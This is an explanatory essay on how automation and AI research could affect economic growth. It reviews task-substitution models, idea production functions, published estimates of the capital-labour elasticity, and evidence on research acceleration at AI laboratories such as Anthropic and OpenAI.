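The first row shows the small gain from free software. The middle row roughly represents cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks that account for half of that share. They put the gain at 18 percent when σ = 0.3. Jones uses an example to explain why the gain is so small. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

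The results are extremely sensitive to σ when s is large. If s is 95 percent, the economy becomes a few times richer when σ is 0.3 and thousands of times richer when σ is 0.75. Nobody knows σ precisely enough to choose between these outcomes on that basis alone.

The variable s is a share of costs, which can be very different from a share of tasks. In the earlier table, 10,000 machines doing 50 of the 100 tasks earned only 1 percent of income, and making them infinitely productive would have raised output only from 198 to 200. So we can't work out the gain from a forecast that AI will do "half of all tasks" unless we also know how much people spend on those tasks today.

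### Moving people to the remaining tasks

The formula assumes that displaced workers do nothing else, as if the finisher in the chair workshop had to carry on alone.

Erdil and Besiroglu let every input move to the tasks that remain. If a fraction f of the tasks stays unautomated and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

This is the previous formula multiplied by 1/f, because each remaining task gets 1/f times as many inputs. If a tenth of the tasks remain and σ = 0.5, output rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold if no inputs are reallocated. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth could be extremely fast for a while even if people kept some essential tasks permanently.

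The truth probably lies between assuming that displaced workers stay idle and assuming that they all move to other work. If AI becomes infinitely good at half of all labour, output at σ = 0.5 rises by 50 percent if the displaced workers stay idle, and doubles if they join the other half while ordinary capital stays where it is. At σ = 0.3, the gains are 19 percent and 48 percent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time and does not always work, but over decades, new workers can choose different occupations.

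The 100-fold figure also depends on a questionable choice of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu took their value from a range of estimates for capital and labour, 0.45 to 0.87, but these are estimates of ε, not σ. If σ is really 0.3 and people still do a tenth of the tasks, the gain is 27-fold, which is still far beyond anything in economic history. If people still do a quarter of the tasks and σ is one third, the gain is eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such an economy might well never reach their threshold of 30 percent growth a year.

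They warn that infinite productivity is a convenient approximation. If AI only adds nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. They also acknowledge that they had no good evidence about f.

Timing matters just as much. A 100-fold rise in output means growth of 30 percent a year if it takes about 18 years, and less than 10 percent if it takes 50. Growth would also be uneven. If σ is 0.5, all inputs can move between tasks, and machines take over one more percent of the original tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent in the first year, by 4 percent when half of the tasks still need people, and by 23 percent when a tenth do. Each step automates the same number of tasks, but later steps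 remove a much larger share of the tasks that still limit output. Slow early growth is therefore weak evidence against fast growth later. Growth would also start slowly if automation were going to stop at 80 percent.

### Can remote work escape the bottleneck?

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, made a much more optimistic estimate for partial automation. Barnett used a language model to classify tasks and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. Barnett then calculated how much output would rise if AI could do the same tasks and the remote workforce grew 1,000-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 10 between remote and in-person work, output would rise about 300-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise 1.5 to 3 times, depending on how far workers move into in-person tasks.

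The elasticity of 10 is based on the Covid-19 pandemic, when a large part of the workforce moved online and output held up well. But employers and workers moved the tasks easiest to do from home, so the shift is weak evidence about other tasks. Governments also supported output with very large stimulus. Both facts make remote work look like a better substitute for in-person work than it is.

Even a perfect estimate from those years would not settle the question, because an elasticity can change as the economy does. A simple example is an economy with 34 units of remote work and 66 of in-person work, which makes two goods that buyers regard as interchangeable. Making four units of the first good takes three units of remote work and one of in-person work, while four units of the second take one of remote work and three of in-person work. As long as both goods are in production, each extra unit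 of remote work adds one unit of output, because firms shift towards the good that uses more of it. An economist would therefore measure perfect substitution between the two kinds of work. But once output has risen from 100 to 264, everyone is making the remote-intensive good, and more remote work adds nothing.

So the 300-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The lower estimate isn't a safe minimum either, because its elasticity of 0.5 came from rough figures on how consumers substitute between food and other goods. The same doubt applies to every calculation here that holds σ constant while output changes by a factor of 20 or 100. The error could also be in the other direction if people find ways to do without a scarce task that now seems essential.

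### Three possible long-run outcomes

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three paths for automation in the long run.

If people always keep some essential tasks, output eventually depends only on how much they can do. Jones and Tonetti use the example of people keeping 5 percent of tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Output may first rise enormously, 20-fold at σ = 0.5 by the infinite-productivity formula, but growth then falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. At the 0.5 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, output per person takes about 139 years to double. The capital share falls towards zero because machines are so abundant that their services cost almost nothing.

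If machines take over every task by some date, output is no longer held back, even if σ is still far below one. A low σ limits output only when some tasks grow more slowly than others, and doubling the number of machines now doubles the amount of every task, so output doubles. Production becomes Y = B·K, where B is output per machine when firms spread machines across tasks in the best way. This starts the capital feedback loop, and if machines keep improving, B rises and growth accelerates.

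Tasks that machines do poorly still matter in such an economy, because they take up a large share of the machines. Suppose a machine can do ten units a year of any of 95 tasks, but only a tenth of a unit of any of the other five. With σ = 0.5, firms use about a third of all machines on those five tasks, and B is 4.8, compared with 10 if machines were equally good at everything. The five tasks make growth slower and more expensive, but they no longer cap output. If B is very low, the loop may still fail, because reinvestment has to exceed depreciation, as in the two-factor model.

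The remaining possibility is that the share of tasks done by people approaches zero but never reaches it. Many growth outcomes are then possible. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy where machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, with no other technical progress. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and in the long run output per worker grows at x/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5 and x is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent a year, and it is still 2 percent after 300 years, when people do only 5 percent of the original tasks.

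In the simulation, the capital share rises from zero to about one third and stays there. People still earn about two thirds of income, even though they do a share of the tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are scarce and essential. Growth accelerates only if x rises over time. However, if x is high enough relative to the rate of investment, the capital share approaches 100 percent and the economy behaves as if it were fully automated.

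Economies on these three paths may look much alike for a long time. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, they are indistinguishable for decades.

### Better machines against wider automation

Real machines improve at the tasks they already do while they take over new ones. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, built a model in which both kinds of progress can balance. (This is Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the model with Aghion; Charles Jones is the other Jones.) Their central result is

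capital share = β/Z,

where β is again the fraction of tasks that machines do and Z is an index of how productive they are at those tasks. Wider automation raises the capital share because machines do more of the work. Better machines lower it because their services become cheaper faster than firms use more of them.

When σ and β are both 0.5 and Z is 1.5, owners of capital receive a third of income. If β rises to 0.6 and Z to 1.8, their share is unchanged and output per worker rises by 56 percent. If instead machines improve until Z doubles to 3 but take over no new tasks, so β stays at 0.5, the capital share falls to a sixth and output per worker rises by only 25 percent. Further improvement in the same tasks could never raise the total gain above 50 percent, which is the limit when tasks that account for a third of costs become infinitely productive.

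Jones and Liu apply this to computers. The number of operations a computer can perform per second has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, while overall productivity has grown modestly. As long as computers do a limited set of tasks, making them faster lowers the cost of those tasks, and growth then depends on the other tasks. Computers stayed economically important because people kept finding new tasks for them.

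Steady growth requires β and Z to rise at the same rate. Aghion and colleagues thought such a balance would be an unlikely coincidence. In a fuller version of Jones and Liu's model, firms choose how much to spend on each kind of innovation, and those choices can produce this balance. Their work shows that a century of stable growth is compatible with a great deal of automation. However, growth is not guaranteed to remain stable, because β cannot rise above one.

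### Data from work as a route to full automation

This leaves open whether machines will eventually learn the hardest tasks, but *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason they might. In its model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it, so people who do work that machines cannot yet do profitably are helping to train machines to replace them.

A low σ speeds this process up because, when tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep doing plenty of the tasks with the least data, and so collects more data about them. Farboodi and colleagues find that people's share of tasks then approaches zero even if capital never changes. If tasks are easy to substitute and extra data soon lose their value, firms may concentrate on what machines already do well, and automation can remain partial. Data that are useful for more than one task make full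 automation more likely. If a chain of such spillovers links every task to every other, the economy approaches full automation whatever σ is.

With a fixed capital stock, people's share of tasks falls more and more slowly, following a power law (in proportion to time raised to a negative power). If the share were 1/t after t years, for example, it would fall to 10 percent in ten years but take another 90 to reach 1 percent.

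Farboodi and colleagues prove that when people can also invest in more capital, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strongly complementary, returns to data diminish steeply and capital depreciates rapidly. Long-run wages stagnate. The extra capital makes it worthwhile to use machines for tasks they still do inefficiently, and ends the dependence on labour that kept ε low.

This is a strong result against the view that a low σ alone rules out explosive growth. It assumes that data never go out of date and that machines can learn any task from enough data. Data about call centres or software accumulate automatically, but a night nurse's work leaves much less of a record, and a robot may need more than data to do it. If even one essential task still needed people, output would again have a ceiling.

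### Which human work is essential?

Setting σ below one assumes that every task is essential. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops this assumption and divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. All other work is supplementary. Restrepo suggests that energy production, logistics, science and national security may be bottlenecks, while arts and crafts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

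Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work if machines and energy are counted, and that computing power grows without limit. Under those assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people could do some of it, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using computers became worthwhile. People may keep doing supplementary work permanently, because automating it never becomes worth the computing power.

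If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A·(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from each unit. Computing power and people are now added together, so a fixed number of people no longer holds back growth. Suppose Q equals H at first and then grows by 20 percent a year. After 25 years labour's share of income has fallen from one half to about 1 percent, and output is growing at almost 20 percent a year. Wages have not fallen, but they have not risen either, because a worker is worth the computing power that the work saves.

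Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so the economy in the model grows only as fast as that assumption allows. The computing power would have to come from the capital feedback loop, in which people invest output in more chips, power stations and robots. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) see this as an important gap. They note that cost can delay automation long after it becomes technically possible, and cite an analysis of computer vision in which employing people remained cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

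In other respects, Thompson and colleagues think Restrepo assumes more than necessary. Growth can continue without limit even if AI cannot do all work, as long as it does enough tasks for output to keep growing as the amount of that work increases. Computers cannot replace athletes, for example, because spectators care about human effort and achievement, but a permanent human task like this limits output only if it is a bottleneck.

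Whether a task is a bottleneck depends partly on what people want as they become richer. Restrepo's model assumes they keep buying things in the same proportions, whereas Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. If people insisted on human teachers and nurses and kept bidding up their pay as incomes rose, as Baumol expected for education, that work would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, even if the rest of the economy could physically run without it.

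## Automated research: theory and evidence from AI laboratories

In most of the models so far, machines either stay as they are or improve at a rate fixed in advance. If machines can also do research, a second feedback loop becomes possible, in which machines produce ideas that improve machines, and the better machines produce more ideas. Research can also remove bottlenecks by finding ways for machines to do tasks that only people could do. But research also consists of many tasks, and people still do some of them.

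### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common form,

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ,

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 50 percent.

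The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ·R^λ/A^(1−φ). If φ is below one, the same research effort produces smaller percentage improvements as technology advances, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

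So steady progress requires ever more research. If R grows by n percent a year, A eventually grows by r·n percent, where r = λ/(1−φ). While people do the research, n cannot exceed population growth for long.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the quality of the software, A, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ), and growth keeps accelerating if φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1. Each doubling of software quality then adds enough researchers to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

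The table shows how much depends on r. It assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 274 years | 590 years |
| 0.8 | 2.5 years | 17 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 3.6 | 24 days | 3.7 years |

In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) report a central estimate of r = 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that covers every case in the table. The underlying data measure efficiency gains in particular kinds of software, with r at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and about 1.4 for image recognition. They give roughly even odds that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, if people do nothing to slow it. Any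 acceleration would eventually end, because r falls as software approaches physical limits.

In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam is much more sceptical. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he expects AI to become superhuman in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. The disagreement may arise partly because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together for decades, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to past progress.

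### A network of research sectors

AI could improve other technologies as well as its own software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which then improve both chips and software. In a second, economic feedback loop, better technology raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

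A simplified version with two sectors shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research tasks in each sector, and the elasticity between research tasks is one. Then 1 percent more AI labour adds f percent to research effort and eventually r·f percent to that sector's technology. Better software and better chips both add to AI labour, so the strength of the technological loop is

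r_S·f_S + r_C·f_C,

where S stands for software and C for chips. Growth accelerates if the sum is above one.

Suppose r is 0.8 for software, so that even fully automated software research would slow down by itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put r for chip technology at about 4. If AI does just 5 percent of chip research, that adds 0.2 (5 percent of 4) and brings the total to 1. If each 1 percent improvement in technology also raises output, and therefore spending on chips, by 0.1 percent, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. Automating a small share of research in a sector with a high r can therefore turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

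Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over every task in software research, so it cannot show whether or when that will happen.

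They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. The result can therefore hold even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as long as people's share of the work keeps shrinking quickly.

### Research tasks that still need people

In 2025 Benjamin Jones applied Baumol's argument to research. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, who build on his model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), write that Jones emphasised that hard-to-improve steps become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. For example, AI may design a drug in an afternoon, but testing it may still require a trial that follows patients for two years.

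The severity of the bottleneck depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Suppose AI becomes 100 times as productive at half of all research tasks, and nobody changes what they work on. Research effort rises tenfold if σ is one, as in the version Bazzichi and colleagues use, but slightly less than doubles if σ is 0.5.

Researchers can move to the tasks that remain, as workers can in the task model. If people do a share h of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research effort can rise by a factor of up to h^(−1/(1−σ)), compared with people doing everything. At σ = 0.5, the maximum rise is fourfold when half of the tasks still need people and 400-fold when 5 percent do. With λ at 0.6, a 400-fold rise would make progress about 36 times as fast at first. So even if some research tasks always needed people, progress could speed up greatly for a time. It would then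 slow down again, because research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

For growth to keep accelerating, h has to keep falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on complementary research tasks, links this to progress in AI itself. When technology improves by 1 percent, the research input from each unit of computing power rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. Put into the idea production function, this gives a condition for acceleration:

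r × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ)) > 1.

If r is 1.2, η is 1 and σ is 0.5, μ must be above 0.42, which means each doubling of technology has to eliminate at least a quarter of the research tasks that people still do. If σ is 0.3, each doubling has to eliminate at least a third.

These numbers illustrate what "fast enough" could mean, though they come from a simpler model than the one with the network. Making AI researchers cheaper does not help if μ is too low, because h then falls too slowly. Automation that is fast enough today may also slow down later. If people always keep 5 percent of the tasks, μ eventually falls to zero and the acceleration ends.

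### Researchers and computing power

AI research could run short of data and computing power as well as people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers all of these inputs and divides computing power into three uses: running AI researchers, running their experiments and training new models. Computing power for experiments matters most if AI improves itself through software alone, because millions of AI researchers might have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

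Whitfill and Wu examined whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. It might, if researchers choose and design their experiments more carefully. But ideas may eventually need large tests that no amount of thought can replace. Let κ be the elasticity of substitution between computing power for research and cognitive labour, whether that labour is human or AI. With a fixed stock of chips and AI that can fully replace human researchers, Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for an explosion in software quality:

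| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| κ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| κ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| κ < 1 | φ > 1 |

Here γ is the weight of computing power in research. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and the sum in the first row is 1.1, so software quality explodes. With the same φ and λ, if κ is one and γ is 0.45, the sum is 0.83 and progress slows. If κ is below one, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

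The estimate of κ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as the relative price changed. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

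Whitfill and Wu then measured the same input as the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run. They divided the company's research computing power by the amount it used for training, because an experiment at close to full scale needs more computing power as AI models grow. With this measure, the estimate of κ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean no substitution at all.

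The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to a researcher, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. That growing share suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes if the price of computing fell, and complements if it rose.

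Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit is weak evidence. The baseline has better data, but if raw computing power were the right measure, controlling for the scale of training should have left the estimate about the same.

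Future progress depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If automated researchers only match people at this, frontier experiments remain a bottleneck under the second specification. If they keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the same chips will support a growing number of useful experiments.

### Limits to working in parallel

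Even with plenty of chips and no human tasks left, a million AI researchers may not get a million times as much done as one. In the standard idea production function, λ, the exponent on research input, is constant, so enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's (2026) report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that such speed is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

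Some steps in AI research also have to happen in order. If a round of experiments takes two weeks and researchers need its results to plan the next, they can complete only 26 rounds a year. More chips allow more experiments in each round, but only faster chips shorten the round. Researchers also have to share results and avoid doing the same work twice. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that help with this, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, whichever is scarcer, research input or the ability to use it in parallel, limits progress.

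The outcome after full automation depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion.

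Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share everything they record. That could bring a large one-time gain. Individual AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more of them. But copies of one model currently tend to have the same blind spots. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 that points to a similar problem among scientists who use AI. They published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5 percent.

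There is little direct evidence on how serious the limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. This would show how large a group can get before its agents start to duplicate each other's work, and the extent to which better coordination tools can raise that number.

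### The pace of progress at Anthropic

AI companies have already automated part of their research, so their progress offers a partial test of these theories. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

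The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

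METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to the use of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers who work faster also need more computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if research computing power stayed fixed, or twice as much of both. After allowing for the likely growth in research computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

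Whether that computing power counts as part of the feedback loop depends on which loop is meant. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is part of the economic feedback loop. A software-only explosion would have to happen without such purchases. Tadepalli's result therefore weakens the case for a software-only explosion more than the case for one in which companies keep investing.

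METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A single doubling of the pace of progress is also compatible with a bottleneck that would soon prevent further acceleration. If κ is 0.5 and labour and computing power have equal weight, even unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort unless computing power grows. Continued acceleration without a matching rise in computing power would be much stronger evidence against a bottleneck.

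Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. Even if the figure were accurate, under Tadepalli's formula 12 times as much labour would make software progress only about four times as fast, with computing power unchanged. The gap can be wider still if AI speeds up only some of each person's work. One commenter on an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the example of people who spend half their time coding. If the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

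### What AI agents can do without people

METR's interviews and OpenAI's data suggest that people still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. At OpenAI, AI agents now do 3.1 workdays for every eight hours people work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). As recently as June, agents did less work than people. They took on more work at every stage of research between January and August 2026, but they rarely did high-level planning.

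OpenAI warns that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, which is Baumol's cost disease within a laboratory. It adds that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but use of the company's coding agent and the supply of computing power had both increased, so the record does not show which of the two had been limiting research.

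Tests that leave the research to AI show more directly which tasks still need people. Many have found that agents can make progress when success is easy to verify, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a team based at Princeton. But in AI research it is often unclear whether an approach is working, and researchers may have to backtrack or try something unconventional.

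To test agents on such open-ended work, the team gave them the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course.

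Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for using AI models unspent. A larger budget would probably not have helped, because the agents lacked the judgement to use what they had. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results fit METR's finding of faster progress, because AI can greatly speed up well-defined work while people decide what to try and when to give up. The six-year simulation starts only once AI can also make those decisions, at least in software research.

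## Statistical estimates of how easily machines replace labour

Whitfill and Wu used only 27 observations to estimate how well computing power replaces AI researchers. Over six decades, economists have published thousands of estimates of the capital-labour elasticity, ε, for machines and workers in general. They have far fewer estimates of the task elasticity, σ, although the predicted gains from partial automation depend more directly on σ. Nearly all of this evidence concerns machines older than today's AI.

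### Measuring ε from prices and quantities

Economists usually assume that firms choose the cheapest mix of machines and workers. The output formula of the two-factor model then implies

log(K/L) = constant + ε·log(w/r) + (ε − 1)·log(A/B),

where w is the wage, r is the yearly cost of using a machine, and A and B are again the productivity of a machine and of a worker. If A/B stays fixed, ε is the slope of the line that relates capital per worker to relative prices. The price differences can come from one country's history, from a comparison of countries or industries, or from plants that face different wages.

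Many studies use only half of this information. Some relate output per worker to wages, and others relate output per unit of capital to the cost of capital. Both methods should give the same ε. But in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), which collects 3,186 published estimates from 121 studies, the estimates from wages average 1.1 and those from the cost of capital average 0.5.

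Differences in productivity between countries may explain part of the gap. Suppose workers in one country are twice as productive as workers in another and have twice as many machines. Output per worker and wages are then both twice as high, so comparing the two countries gives an elasticity of one, whatever the true ε is. Economists also have to calculate the cost of capital from interest rates, taxes and depreciation, and random errors in measuring it generally pull the estimated response towards zero.

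### Why technical change gets in the way

The last term of the equation causes the deepest problem, because nobody observes A and B directly. Suppose that over several decades capital per worker doubles, and the wage also doubles relative to the cost of a machine. If technical change favoured neither input, ε must be one. But suppose workers also became twice as productive relative to machines, so that A/B halved. The equation then predicts that capital per worker rises by a factor of

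2^ε × (1/2)^(ε−1) = 2,

which is correct for every value of ε. The same history fits an economy where machines barely replace people and one where they replace them easily.

This example resembles the actual record, because capital's share of income stays constant when capital per worker and relative wages rise in proportion. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) cites a general proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) that data over time on output, inputs and what each input adds to output are not enough to determine ε.

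Economists can get around this problem by making an assumption about technical change, but their estimate then depends on that assumption. Oberfield and Raval give the example of Berndt, who in 1976 assumed that technical change in the United States favoured neither capital nor labour and found an ε of one. Later studies that allowed technical change to favour one or the other found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

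Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, finds strong evidence that the productivities of capital and labour trade off against each other over time. Young suggests this might be because tasks move between labour and capital, as they do under automation in the task model. Jones and Tonetti report that Young estimates ε at around 0.4 to 0.5, using a production function with capital, labour and goods bought from other firms. If Young is right about the trade-off, neutral technical change is a poor starting assumption.

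The other solution is to find differences in wages or machine prices that are unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval do this with data on individual factories.

### Comparing factories

American factories in different places pay different wages but can buy much the same machines at similar prices. If ε is 0.4 and local wages are 10 percent higher, a plant should use about 4 percent more capital per worker, so its spending on capital relative to labour should be about 6 percent lower. Oberfield and Raval use estimates of this response from five censuses of manufacturing between 1987 and 2007, each covering more than 180,000 plants. Local wage differences persist for decades, so the estimates should capture how plants adjust in the long run.

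High wages might still reflect better technology or more skilled workers, which would push the estimate towards one. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeat the estimate using only the part of the wage differences that they can predict from other causes. One is climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Another is the growth of local industries outside manufacturing, which compete with manufacturers for workers. The estimates of ε stay between about 0.3 and 0.6, close to the 0.3 to 0.5 from the simple comparison.

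A whole industry can replace labour more easily than any of its plants can. When wages rise, plants that use little labour gain a cost advantage and take customers from the others. Oberfield and Raval's formula, slightly simplified, is

ε for the industry = (1 − χ)·(ε for a plant) + χ·d,

where χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, from zero to one, and d measures how strongly business shifts between plants when their costs change. In 1987, ε for a plant was about 0.43, χ averaged 0.1 and d averaged 2.9. This gives about 0.68, the average that Oberfield and Raval report for industries. Shifts between industries then raise the figure for all of manufacturing to 0.72. For the whole period, they put it between 0.5 and 0.7.

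They also allow for plants that open or close when wages change. Under these broader assumptions, the average range is 0.35 to 0.65, so the conclusion that ε is below one still holds. This is probably the cleanest evidence on ε, but it covers only manufacturing, and much of the work AI might take over first is in offices.

### Publication bias

Most estimates come from less careful comparisons, and publication bias makes the published ones an unrepresentative sample of what researchers found. Suppose the true ε is 0.5 and the data are noisy. One researcher gets −0.3, sees that this makes no economic sense and tries another method. Another gets 1.3, which is just as far from the truth but looks plausible, and publishes it. Each decision is reasonable, but together they raise the average published estimate.

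Gechert and colleagues tested for it by relating each estimate to its standard error, a measure of how imprecise it is. Without publication bias, imprecise estimates should miss the true value about equally often in both directions. Instead, the average estimate follows the line

0.49 + 0.88 × standard error.

An estimate with a standard error of 0.5 is therefore about 0.93 on average, while a perfectly precise one would be about 0.49. Using another method, Gechert and colleagues calculate that researchers are six times as likely to publish a positive estimate as a negative one. They also find 30 estimates just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and only nine just below it.

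The pattern could arise without selective reporting if some methods produce estimates that are both larger and less precise. Gechert and colleagues checked this by using only the differences in precision that come from sample size. The corrected average fell further, to 0.28, with a wide margin of error. Several other corrections gave values between about 0.4 and 0.55.

Correcting for publication bias alone reduces the average estimate of ε from 0.9 to about 0.5. The figure of 0.3 often quoted from this work also depends on two other choices. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, which lowers the estimate by about 0.2. They also prefer methods that use the cost of capital to methods that use wages alone, which lowers it by nearly 0.3. Applying a longer list of their preferred methods also gives 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval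 from −0.01 to 0.60. With country-level data instead, the estimate is 0.50, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81.

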